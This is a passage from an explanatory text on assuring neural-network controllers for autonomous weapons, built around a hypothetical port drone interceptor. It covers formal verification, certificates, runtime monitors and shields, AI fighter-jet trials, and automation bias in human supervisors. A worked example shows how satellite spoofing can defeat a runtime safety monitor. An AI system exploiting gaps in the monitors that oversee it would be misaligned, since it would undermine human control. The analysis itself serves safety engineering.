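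Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and its five outputs determine whether the advice is "clear of conflict" or one of various turns. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

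Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. This annual contest runs verifiers on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 standard queries about the ACAS Xu networks, within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases and was false in the other 47, so verification is also a good way to find faults. A deliberately simple entry that used straight-line bounds without splitting settled only 92 of the 186.

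The 2026 contest had 24 sets of problems in its main track, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. Some of them come close to what a weapon's controller would need:

| Problem set | Coefficients | Inputs | Queries | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
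| Stability of a small simulated quadcopter | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Indoor objects seen from a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

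The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or about 94 per cent. A developer with a new network shouldn't expect the same success rate, because participants propose the problems and vote on which to include, and proposers often shrink their networks so that the tools can handle them. The number of coefficients is also a poor predictor of difficulty. The moving-camera networks are among the larger ones in the table, but each query allows the camera to move only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn a tiny fraction of a degree.

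Verification software also makes mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. A false alarm does little harm, because developers can run the supposed counterexample and see that nothing goes wrong. False proofs are dangerous, and in most of the contest they are discovered only if another verifier finds a real counterexample. The organisers partly address this by including 100 networks built from logical formulas whose answers they already know. It would be better if each verifier wrote out its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check it, which the organisers describe as a longer-term goal.

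That check would matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. The contest recorded no wrong answers from it, but an approving official would want more evidence than that.

### From one command to a whole flight

Proving that each command lies in a permitted set doesn't prove that the interceptor stays out of the corridor, which depends on a long sequence of commands and on how the aircraft responds. The next state is

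$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t, \pi(x_t)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the learned controller and $f$ is the model of the vehicle. The obvious approach is to give the verifier one copy of the network for each time step. At ten commands a second, a 60-second pursuit needs 600 copies. If each had 300 ReLUs, the verifier would face 180,000 of them.

Reachability analysis avoids this by working with sets of states. It starts with every state the vehicle might begin in, calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the vehicle is safe for the steps calculated. The analysis can also run backwards from the goal.

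The sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose the interceptor is up to 1 m to either side of its planned track and the controller halves this error at every step. After ten steps the true error is at most a millimetre. Simple interval arithmetic, however, treats the error (between −1 and 1 m) and the correction (between −½ and ½ m) as unrelated, so the computed error after one step lies between −1.5 and 1.5 m. After ten steps the computed limit is about 58 m. The two-ReLU example has the same fault, but it is worse here because it compounds. Better tools describe the sets with shapes that keep track of how quantities depend on one another, but they need more computation.

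In a method called k-induction, the verifier tries to show that from any state, not just an initial one, if the requirement has held for $k$ steps in a row, it must hold on the next. If this succeeds, and a check shows that the requirement holds for the first $k$ steps of a flight, then it holds however long the flight lasts.

### Certificates

A certificate reduces a claim about whole flights to a claim about single steps. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

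- $B(x) \le 0$ for every state in which a flight can start.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every forbidden state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B$ is still at most 0 one step later.

A flight then starts at or below zero and can never get above it, so it never reaches a forbidden state.

For the port interceptor flying towards the corridor, let $v$ be its closing speed in m/s and $s$ the distance in metres that it has left before it breaks the 10 m limit. Braking at 10 m/s² from speed $v$ takes $v^2/20$ metres, so a natural choice is

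$$B = \frac{v^2}{20} - s$$

which is positive when the interceptor can no longer stop in time. At 40 m/s it needs 80 m to stop. With 90 m left $B$ is −10, and with 70 m left it is +10. Under full braking $v^2/20$ and $s$ shrink by the same amount, so $B$ stays constant. If the interceptor can also accelerate at 10 m/s², a wrong command lasting a tenth of a second raises $B$ by less than 8. The certificate is therefore valid if the controller brakes fully whenever $B$ is between −8 and 0. That is a question about the network alone, and a verifier can try to answer it. The same function can also serve during flight, as the basis of a filter that overrides unsafe commands.

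A barrier certificate would accept an interceptor that never moved. To prove that a vehicle also gets somewhere, engineers use a Lyapunov function, like the one for the oven, that falls at every step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas in one function $V$. For some numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy

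$$
\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every starting state} \\
V(x) - V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every state outside the goal with } V(x) \le \beta \\
V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every forbidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

$V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ with every step, so it can't climb to $\alpha$, where the forbidden states begin. If $V$ has a lowest value, it can't fall forever, so the vehicle must reach the goal. This also gives a deadline. If $V$ starts at no more than 30, never goes below 0 and falls by at least 0.1 per step, the vehicle arrives within about 300 steps, or 30 seconds at ten steps a second. The conditions apply only until the vehicle arrives.

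The hard part is finding $V$. For simple machines, an engineer can often derive it by hand, as with the oven. For more complicated ones, developers can train a second neural network to act as $V$, use a verifier to check the conditions, and retrain on any counterexamples. Mandal and colleagues make this easier by fixing the value of $V$ in advance inside the goal and in forbidden states, so that the condition on forbidden states holds automatically. They also link several certificates together to cover a larger region than a single certificate could.

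### Docking a simulated spacecraft

The group tested these methods on a docking problem that it developed with GE Aerospace and the US Air Force. A 12 kg spacecraft has to reach a small square around another spacecraft while keeping its speed below a limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at a distance of 150 m to 0.2 m/s near the target. A network trained by reinforcement learning controls the thrust. Since verifiers work best with straight lines, the researchers replaced the curved speed limit with a slightly stricter one made of straight segments.

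They also had to make the problem much smaller. A companion paper by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describes cutting each of the controller's two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and starting the spacecraft within 5 m of its target instead of 150 m. They also changed the reward, and removed some of the controller's inputs because these inputs made its paths less regular and harder to verify.

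With these changes, the researchers used k-induction to prove that the spacecraft always arrives, and used certificates to produce a controller that provably obeys the speed limit. Several kinds of reachability analysis failed on the same problem. The result is an advance because the proofs cover whole flights under a learned controller. But a starting area with a radius of 5 m is 900 times smaller than one with a radius of 150 m. Two spacecraft drifting together at walking pace or less are also far easier to model than an interceptor in gusty air, and the target spacecraft does not try to get away. The researchers were still working on scaling the method back up.

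The quadcopter problems in the 2026 competition are closer to the interceptor. In them, verifiers use a learned Lyapunov function to check whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadcopter stable. Two verifiers settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, while no other entry settled more than nine. But the aircraft moves in only two dimensions, and the proposers replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them.

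### Statistical guarantees

Designing a controller that is safe in every scenario is undecidable for general nonlinear machines under continuous disturbance, so no algorithm can solve every case. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, give a weaker guarantee that applies to larger controllers. With confidence at least $1-\delta$, the probability that a random scenario leads to a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. They set both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to 1 per cent.

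Their method alternates between training and checking:

1. It trains a controller on a small set of simulated scenarios. It makes many random changes to the coefficients, simulates the results and moves towards the changes that worked.
2. It tests the controller on new random scenarios, looking for broken safety rules or a score below a promised minimum.
3. If any scenario fails, it adds that scenario to the training set and trains again. If well over 1,000 in a row pass, it stops and issues the guarantee.

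The team applied this to standard simulated robots, including a humanoid that has to run without falling. The humanoid's guaranteed minimum score was 12,240, higher than the average scores published for ten ordinary learning methods. A four-legged robot's guaranteed minimum was well below the best published averages. The team also ran the safety check on 25 publicly available controllers, and 19 failed. Controllers from the new method still passed when the team added 1 per cent random noise to sensors and motors.

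This takes a great deal of computing. The humanoid took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, about 10,900 processor-hours in total. Ordinary methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

The guarantee is weaker than some of the paper's wording suggests. Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the certificate would allow it to fall once in 100 runs. At that rate the port interceptor could enter the corridor ten times in 1,000 flights, far too often to count as "improbable" under MIL-STD-882E. Developers could choose a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the number of simulations needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. The probability also applies to scenarios drawn at random from a distribution the developers chose, so it may not hold against an enemy, who would not choose scenarios at random.

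*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies a similar protocol to small robot controllers. It searches for a controller and a region of starting conditions together, and the guarantee applies only inside that region. An operator who knows the region could refuse to launch from outside it. Some verifiers offer a comparable compromise. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has a mode that handles larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

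### How much a proof can establish

The case for formal proof is strongest for a small controller that works from a few measured quantities, as the interceptor's steering might. Its inputs would be positions and speeds, much like those of the ACAS Xu networks. Checks on those networks that once took days now take verifiers under two minutes. Against an enemy, a proof also has an advantage over any number of random tests. If it covers every wind up to 15 m/s and every target position, the enemy can't find an exception within those limits. When a proof fails, the counterexample often shows the developers what to fix.

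However, the proof concerns a model of the vehicle. The barrier for the interceptor assumes that it can brake at 10 m/s². If a weak battery reduces this to 8 m/s², stopping from 40 m/s takes 100 m instead of 80 m. An interceptor that starts to brake with 80 m left then overshoots the limit by 20 m and ends up 10 m inside the corridor, even though the proof contains no mistake. The usual remedy is to prove the property for a range of braking rates. Replacing $v^2/20$ with $v^2/16$ covers everything down to 8 m/s², but at 40 m/s the interceptor then has to start braking 20 m earlier, and somebody still has to show by measurement that it never brakes more weakly than 8 m/s². The model also includes the arithmetic. Many verifiers assume exact numbers, but an onboard computer rounds them, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may fail in practice.

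Camera images are a harder problem, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain a helicopter. Verifiers mostly check small changes to one particular photograph, far smaller than the change from seeing a real helicopter from a new angle at dusk. Ladner and colleagues report results on small colour photographs for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One network labels 84 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and for 66 per cent a verifier could prove that the label stays correct if every colour value shifts by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network and shifts of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

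One partial remedy, used in the competition's taxiing problems, is to put an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and draws what the camera would see. The controller then steers from that picture. The combined network has only four inputs, and several verifiers settled all 60 queries about it. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, which may not include, for example, the shadow of a new crane. Developers can also leave the camera out of the proof by assuming that the measured position is within, say, 3 m of the true one and testing that assumption separately. This works for steering but not for classification, because mistaking a helicopter for an attack drone can't be treated as a small measurement error.

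A proof applies to one particular set of coefficients, so retraining the network or compressing it to fit a smaller onboard computer voids the proof. For small networks, the simplest solution is to run the verifier again. At 116 seconds each, all 186 ACAS Xu queries take at most six hours when run one after another. If the proof relies on a certificate, developers can keep the old $V$ and recheck only the condition that it falls at every step, because the other two conditions don't involve the controller. The rechecked condition may no longer hold, however. NNV can also prove some properties for every network whose coefficients lie within a small distance of the original. That would cover slight changes such as rounding, but retraining can easily move the coefficients further.

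## Restraining a controller while it operates

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that nobody has proved safe. When the controller is about to break a safety rule, a separate monitor overrides it and a simpler fallback takes over. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the code that switches control, all of which can be short hand-written programs. Retraining the port interceptor's network would invalidate a proof about the network but not remove this protection, because the monitor works the same way whatever the controller commands.

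The US Air Force already protects human pilots this way. Its F-16s carry an automatic system that compares the jet's path with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. The system works even when nobody can verify what the pilot will do next, as when a pilot has blacked out in a hard turn.

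### The Simplex design

The classic version of runtime assurance is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. At each step, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's command would take the vehicle. In slightly different symbols, *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

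$$u = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if } \hat{x} \in S \\ u_B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_L$ is the learned controller's command, $u_B$ is the fallback's command, and $\hat{x}$ is the state the monitor predicts if the system executes $u_L$. The safe set $S$ contains the states from which the system can still avoid breaking a safety rule. It excludes some states in which the vehicle has not yet broken any rule but is too close to its limit to stop in time.

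To turn this into a calculation for the port, let $d$ be the interceptor's distance in metres from a keep-out line 10 m outside the helicopter corridor, $v$ its closing speed and $a$ its maximum braking. Then define

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is the room that would remain after an emergency stop. The safe set is every state with $h \ge 0$. This is the barrier certificate from the proofs with its sign reversed, except that the onboard computer now evaluates it many times a second during the flight.

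An interceptor flying at 40 m/s needs 80 m to stop, so with perfect information the monitor could let it come within 80 m of the line before braking. But if 0.2 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking, the interceptor covers another 8 m. If the measured position could be wrong by 30 m, the line may be 30 m closer than it appears. The fallback must therefore take over at 80 + 8 + 30 = 118 m from the line.

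The allowance for delay is larger below the interceptor's top speed of 40 m/s, because the interceptor may be accelerating while the monitor reacts. Before adding the position error, the same sum gives 45 + 6 = 51 m at 30 m/s, but an interceptor accelerating at 10 m/s² would reach 32 m/s during the delay and need 57.4 m.

These margins reduce what the interceptor can do. At 50 m from the line, it may approach the line at no more than 18 m/s, even if it isn't accelerating. It can't enter the last 30 m, so it couldn't reach an attack drone that flew along that strip.

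Engineers differ over how much verification the fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach in which engineers verify the fallback, monitor and switch heavily in advance. In another, they assume nothing about the fallback. The onboard computer repeatedly simulates the fallback a short way into the future and stores the latest path found to be safe, so the vehicle can return to that path at any time. This method suits machines whose set of safe states has no simple formula, but it depends on an accurate simulation running in real time.

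### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to rules in temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calculates a shield by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment moves and the system responds. The system loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state, so it must avoid every state from which the environment could force it into one. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

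Suppose the port interceptor's shield makes one decision a second and can choose between holding speed and braking. If the interceptor is moving at 40 m/s and is 125 m from the keep-out line, holding speed for a second leaves 85 m, which is enough to stop. At 115 m, it would leave 75 m, which is too short, so the shield removes "hold speed" from the permitted commands even though the interceptor is still nearly three seconds from the line.

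Developers can place the shield before the controller, where it provides a list of safe commands to choose from, or after the controller, where it replaces only unsafe commands. Either kind of shield can also operate during training, which protects a real aircraft while its controller learns by trial and error.

The guarantee holds for any learning method, but only if the model of the environment includes everything the real environment might do. The model can be crude as long as it includes too many possibilities rather than too few. Designers can set a generous limit for wind, but setting one for an enemy who adapts is much harder. If they allow for every conceivable enemy move, the shield may permit the interceptor only to stay at its base.

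### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then brakes at full strength. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how fast the margin $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

The dot denotes change per second, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls towards zero as the margin does, so $h$ never becomes negative.

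Let $u$ be the interceptor's braking. Its distance from the line shrinks at rate $v$ and its speed falls at rate $u$, which gives

$$\dot{h} = -v + \frac{v\,u}{a}$$

Putting this into the inequality and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

At 100 m and 40 m/s, $h$ is 20. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the interceptor must brake at 10 × (1 − 20/40) = 5 m/s² or more. If the learned controller is already braking that hard, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it raises the command to 5 m/s².

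The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter steps in. This table gives the minimum braking in m/s² at a closing speed of 40 m/s, leaving out delay and position error:

| Distance from the line | Simplex switch | α = 0.5/s | α = 1/s | α = 2/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 m | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 m | 0 | 8.75 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 80 m | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Designers subtract 38 m from $h$ to account for delay and position error at this speed, so the 5 m/s² in the example applies at 138 m instead of 100 m.

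If the interceptor starts inside the safe set, the required braking never exceeds $a$, because $h$ already accounts for the stopping distance. If $h$ were just the distance $d$, the filter could require more braking than the aircraft can produce. For complicated machines, finding a suitable $h$ is the hardest part of the work.

Singletary and colleagues' software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees, which avoids having to find a formula. It counts the aircraft as safe if that turn would keep it within its limits. The pilot has full control far from any limit, but as the aircraft nears one, Guardrails mixes the pilot's commands with a growing share of the backup's.

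Guardrails ran on a modified F-16 in September 2024, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. Guardrails kept the jet within its altitude limits and inside the boundary. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them.

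The tests are good evidence that a barrier function can restrain a fast aircraft even with a crude model, which treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. They did not involve a learned controller. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. Guardrails had no rule against this, so it could work as designed while the jet became dangerously slow. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The first author runs a company that sells safety software of this kind.

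Two related results are more relevant to the port. The same group's filter stopped a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h (28 m/s) before it crossed a virtual wall. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a barrier-function filter supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and steered around another aircraft, but only in simulation.

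### The ASTM standard

The American standards body ASTM International set detailed requirements for the monitor-and-fallback design in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard, which ASTM lists as active, is mainly for drones containing software that normal aviation methods cannot certify, such as machine learning.

Under F3269, the designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must not cross and a trigger threshold inside them. For the port, the bound would be the keep-out line, and the threshold at full speed would be 118 m from it. The designer must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Another component checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, for example by comparing independent measurements.

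The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions where both the monitor and the fallback work:

$$D = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{fallback}}$$

If the monitor needs a position fix that is available only within 3 km of the port, and full braking works only in winds below 15 m/s, the interceptor may fly only within both limits. The standard offers no protection outside them.

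ASTM recommends setting the threshold to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate, which it leaves to each project to decide, and preventing rapid switching between the controller and the fallback. A false alarm on a civil drone usually means a delayed delivery, but on the interceptor it could let an attack drone through.

F3269 is attractive to a military that wants to update software quickly, because developers can replace the unproved controller with few changes to the original approval. But the monitor enforces only the rules it was given. A retrained controller could stay within the corridor but be worse than the old one at choosing when to attack. The standard warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

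### The X-62A dogfights

The most demanding public trials of learned controllers have taken place in full-size fighters. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme with the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's heavily modified F-16. Before the flights, AI controllers won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), developers had not yet trained these controllers to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

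Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI flights in December 2022 alone, shared between DARPA's ACE programme and one of its own, so some of these may be among the 21. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the early flights but some differences from simulation. In September 2023 the jet spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16, first defending and then attacking, at up to 1,200 mph and as close as 2,000 feet.

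The team relied on two existing safeguards. One was a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, said that after a trip things look bad at first and then slowly improve. He said every AI test flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

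The other safeguard was the two pilots in the cockpit, who could switch the AI off at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. It is unclear whether any automatic trips occurred, and no count of them appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often the AI approached a dangerous state. Officials also declined to say how often it beat the human pilot.

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the flights continued in 2024. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later rode in the jet while the AI manoeuvred against a simulated threat. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

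### The Gripen E and later trials

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence company, flew a learned controller called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter three times in 2025, first on 28 May (Joint Forces News, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E*, 2025). Helsing (2025) attributes Centaur's skill to self-play reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by fighting versions of itself.

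Centaur flew the Gripen E in practice combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot still decided whether to use force, so the aircraft was not operating as an autonomous weapon. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* notes that the pilot could also take back control. On the third flight, against a real Gripen D, the testers varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off data from the command system, according to Saab (2025). This was a modest test of distribution shift. There is apparently no public information on how often the pilot intervened, what limits the aircraft's software enforced, or who won the engagements.

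The newest trials come closer to the port interceptor's job. In April 2026, the X-62A, under AI control, used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Lockheed Martin counted 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. In a parallel programme, the Test Pilot School tried "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its users set. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not list the limits or say whether the rules or a pilot ever had to intervene.

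The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a separate project that trained an AI to evade missiles and also tested software that monitors how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could warn of distribution shift before the aircraft reached a safety limit.

These trials show that a team can test learned controllers in fast jets without an accident if it limits the controllers and has trained pilots aboard. They give less support to fielding a weapon with nobody aboard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a similar flight test, explicitly assumes a safety pilot ready to take over, flight scenarios planned in advance, and no adversary.

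### Where the method fails for weapons

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor might switch to it. An F-16 about to hit the ground can nearly always pull up, but a weapon may have no comparably safe action. If the port interceptor stops and hovers, it may be carrying an armed warhead above a ferry while its battery is failing. A fixed-wing munition cannot hover. If the interceptor returns to base, it may cross the path of another interceptor, and if it destroys itself, the wreckage falls on whatever is below. Breaking off the interception also lets the attack drone continue towards the port.

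Designers can reduce this problem by giving the interceptor several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them. F3269 requires such a rule when more than one fallback is available. For example, the interceptor might hover over water, climb if a ship is below, and disarm its warhead in either case. But each addition complicates the fallback, and its simplicity was the reason for trusting it.

The monitor also depends on sensors, often the same ones as the controller. Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite signals that make the interceptor appear 100 m farther from the corridor than it is. The monitor takes over when the measured distance to the keep-out line is 118 m, but the true distance is only 18 m. Delay and braking use up 88 m, so the interceptor stops 70 m beyond the line and 60 m inside the corridor. The monitor's calculation was correct, but the position error was larger than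 the 30 m it allowed for.

The interceptor could check its satellite position against two independent sources, ground radar and its own record of speed and direction, and ground itself if they disagree. This makes deception harder but gives the enemy another way to stop the interceptor, by creating interference strong enough to cause a disagreement.

A position check can't establish whether a target is lawful, so the monitor can't enforce the target requirement any more than a proof could. An interceptor could satisfy every other rule and still fly straight at a crewed helicopter that had strayed out of its corridor. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, in effect a monitor for the laws of war, had the same weakness.

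The developers could add a second classifier that must agree before the interceptor attacks. If each classifier mislabels 1 per cent of helicopters as attack drones and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for one helicopter in 10,000. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, perhaps because both learned from similar images, both will be wrong for one in 200. The second classifier is still worth having, but the developers can only find out how much it helps by measuring it.

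Research on civil vehicles has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work focused mainly on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. Its own monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its mission, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. These checks are useful, but they too are calculations from known quantities.

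### The human supervisor as a safeguard

F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback, and a common proposal for autonomous weapons is a human supervisor with a stop button. Like any other safeguard, the supervisor has a response time and an error rate.

Suppose the port's supervisor needs three seconds to notice that the interceptor is heading for the corridor, understand the problem and press the button. At 40 m/s the interceptor covers 120 m in that time. With 80 m for braking and 30 m for position error, the supervisor would have to start reacting when the interceptor is 230 m from the line, compared with 118 m for the automatic monitor. A person is therefore poorly suited to keeping the interceptor out of the corridor. Having the supervisor check the target is more promising, because an attack drone that appears 5 km away and flies at 50 m/s takes 100 seconds to arrive. But the extra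 time may help little if the supervisor's screen shows only a dot and the label "attack drone, 97%".

People also tend to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent of responses followed it, although the gauges showed it was wrong. These percentages may not apply to trained air-defence crews, but professional pilots made similar errors in related experiments.

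### The Patriot cases of 2003

The best-known military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that classifies radar tracks and can recommend or carry out an attack. Its failures in the Iraq war are evidence about the people supervising it, but not about neural networks, because the system used hand-written rules.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to receive the wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and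 it covered generic threats more than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after his instruments warned that a radar was targeting him. No one was injured. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that a supervising officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire.

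The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that with about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, the system had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely. An interceptor network operating every day over a busy port would also accumulate such opportunities.

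Less automation would not necessarily have prevented such deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### Whether interfaces and training help

Defenders of human supervision reply that these were failures of displays, communications and training, all of which militaries can improve. The Defense Science Board itself recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the Patriot's software, displays and training. Some experimental evidence supports this view.

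John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a better display in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated landing approaches in icy conditions with advice from an aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. Such a display would help the port's supervisor only if the classifier's confidence is accurate, and a network can assign high confidence to its classification of an object unlike anything in its training data.

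Training has had mixed results. In 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the aid had missed. They also found that two people working together did no better than one. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience failures of an aid during training. Those participants checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

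John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army after 2003, was more doubtful about fielded systems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are badly suited to watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His judgement comes from long experience with one weapon rather than a controlled experiment, but unlike the laboratory studies, it concerns real crews working under real pressures.

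The evidence supports using better displays and training to reduce supervisors' errors, but it does not justify relying on a supervisor to catch a particular software error. Requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from the Geneva talks, would not by itself give supervisors more time or better information; designers would have to provide both. If the interceptor's classifier mislabels one helicopter in 10,000, most supervisors will never see this error in service. Instructors would have to stage such errors in a simulator often enough for supervisors to keep expecting them.

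## How an opponent changes the safety problem

Wind is as likely to push the port interceptor away from the helicopter corridor as towards it, but an enemy would always push it towards the corridor. Suppose 100 pushes each move the interceptor 1 m sideways and the controller never corrects its course. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel out, and the interceptor typically ends up about 10 m off course. The chance that all 100 go the same way is about 2 in 10³⁰. An opponent who chooses the direction can make all 100 go the same way and move the interceptor the full 100 m.

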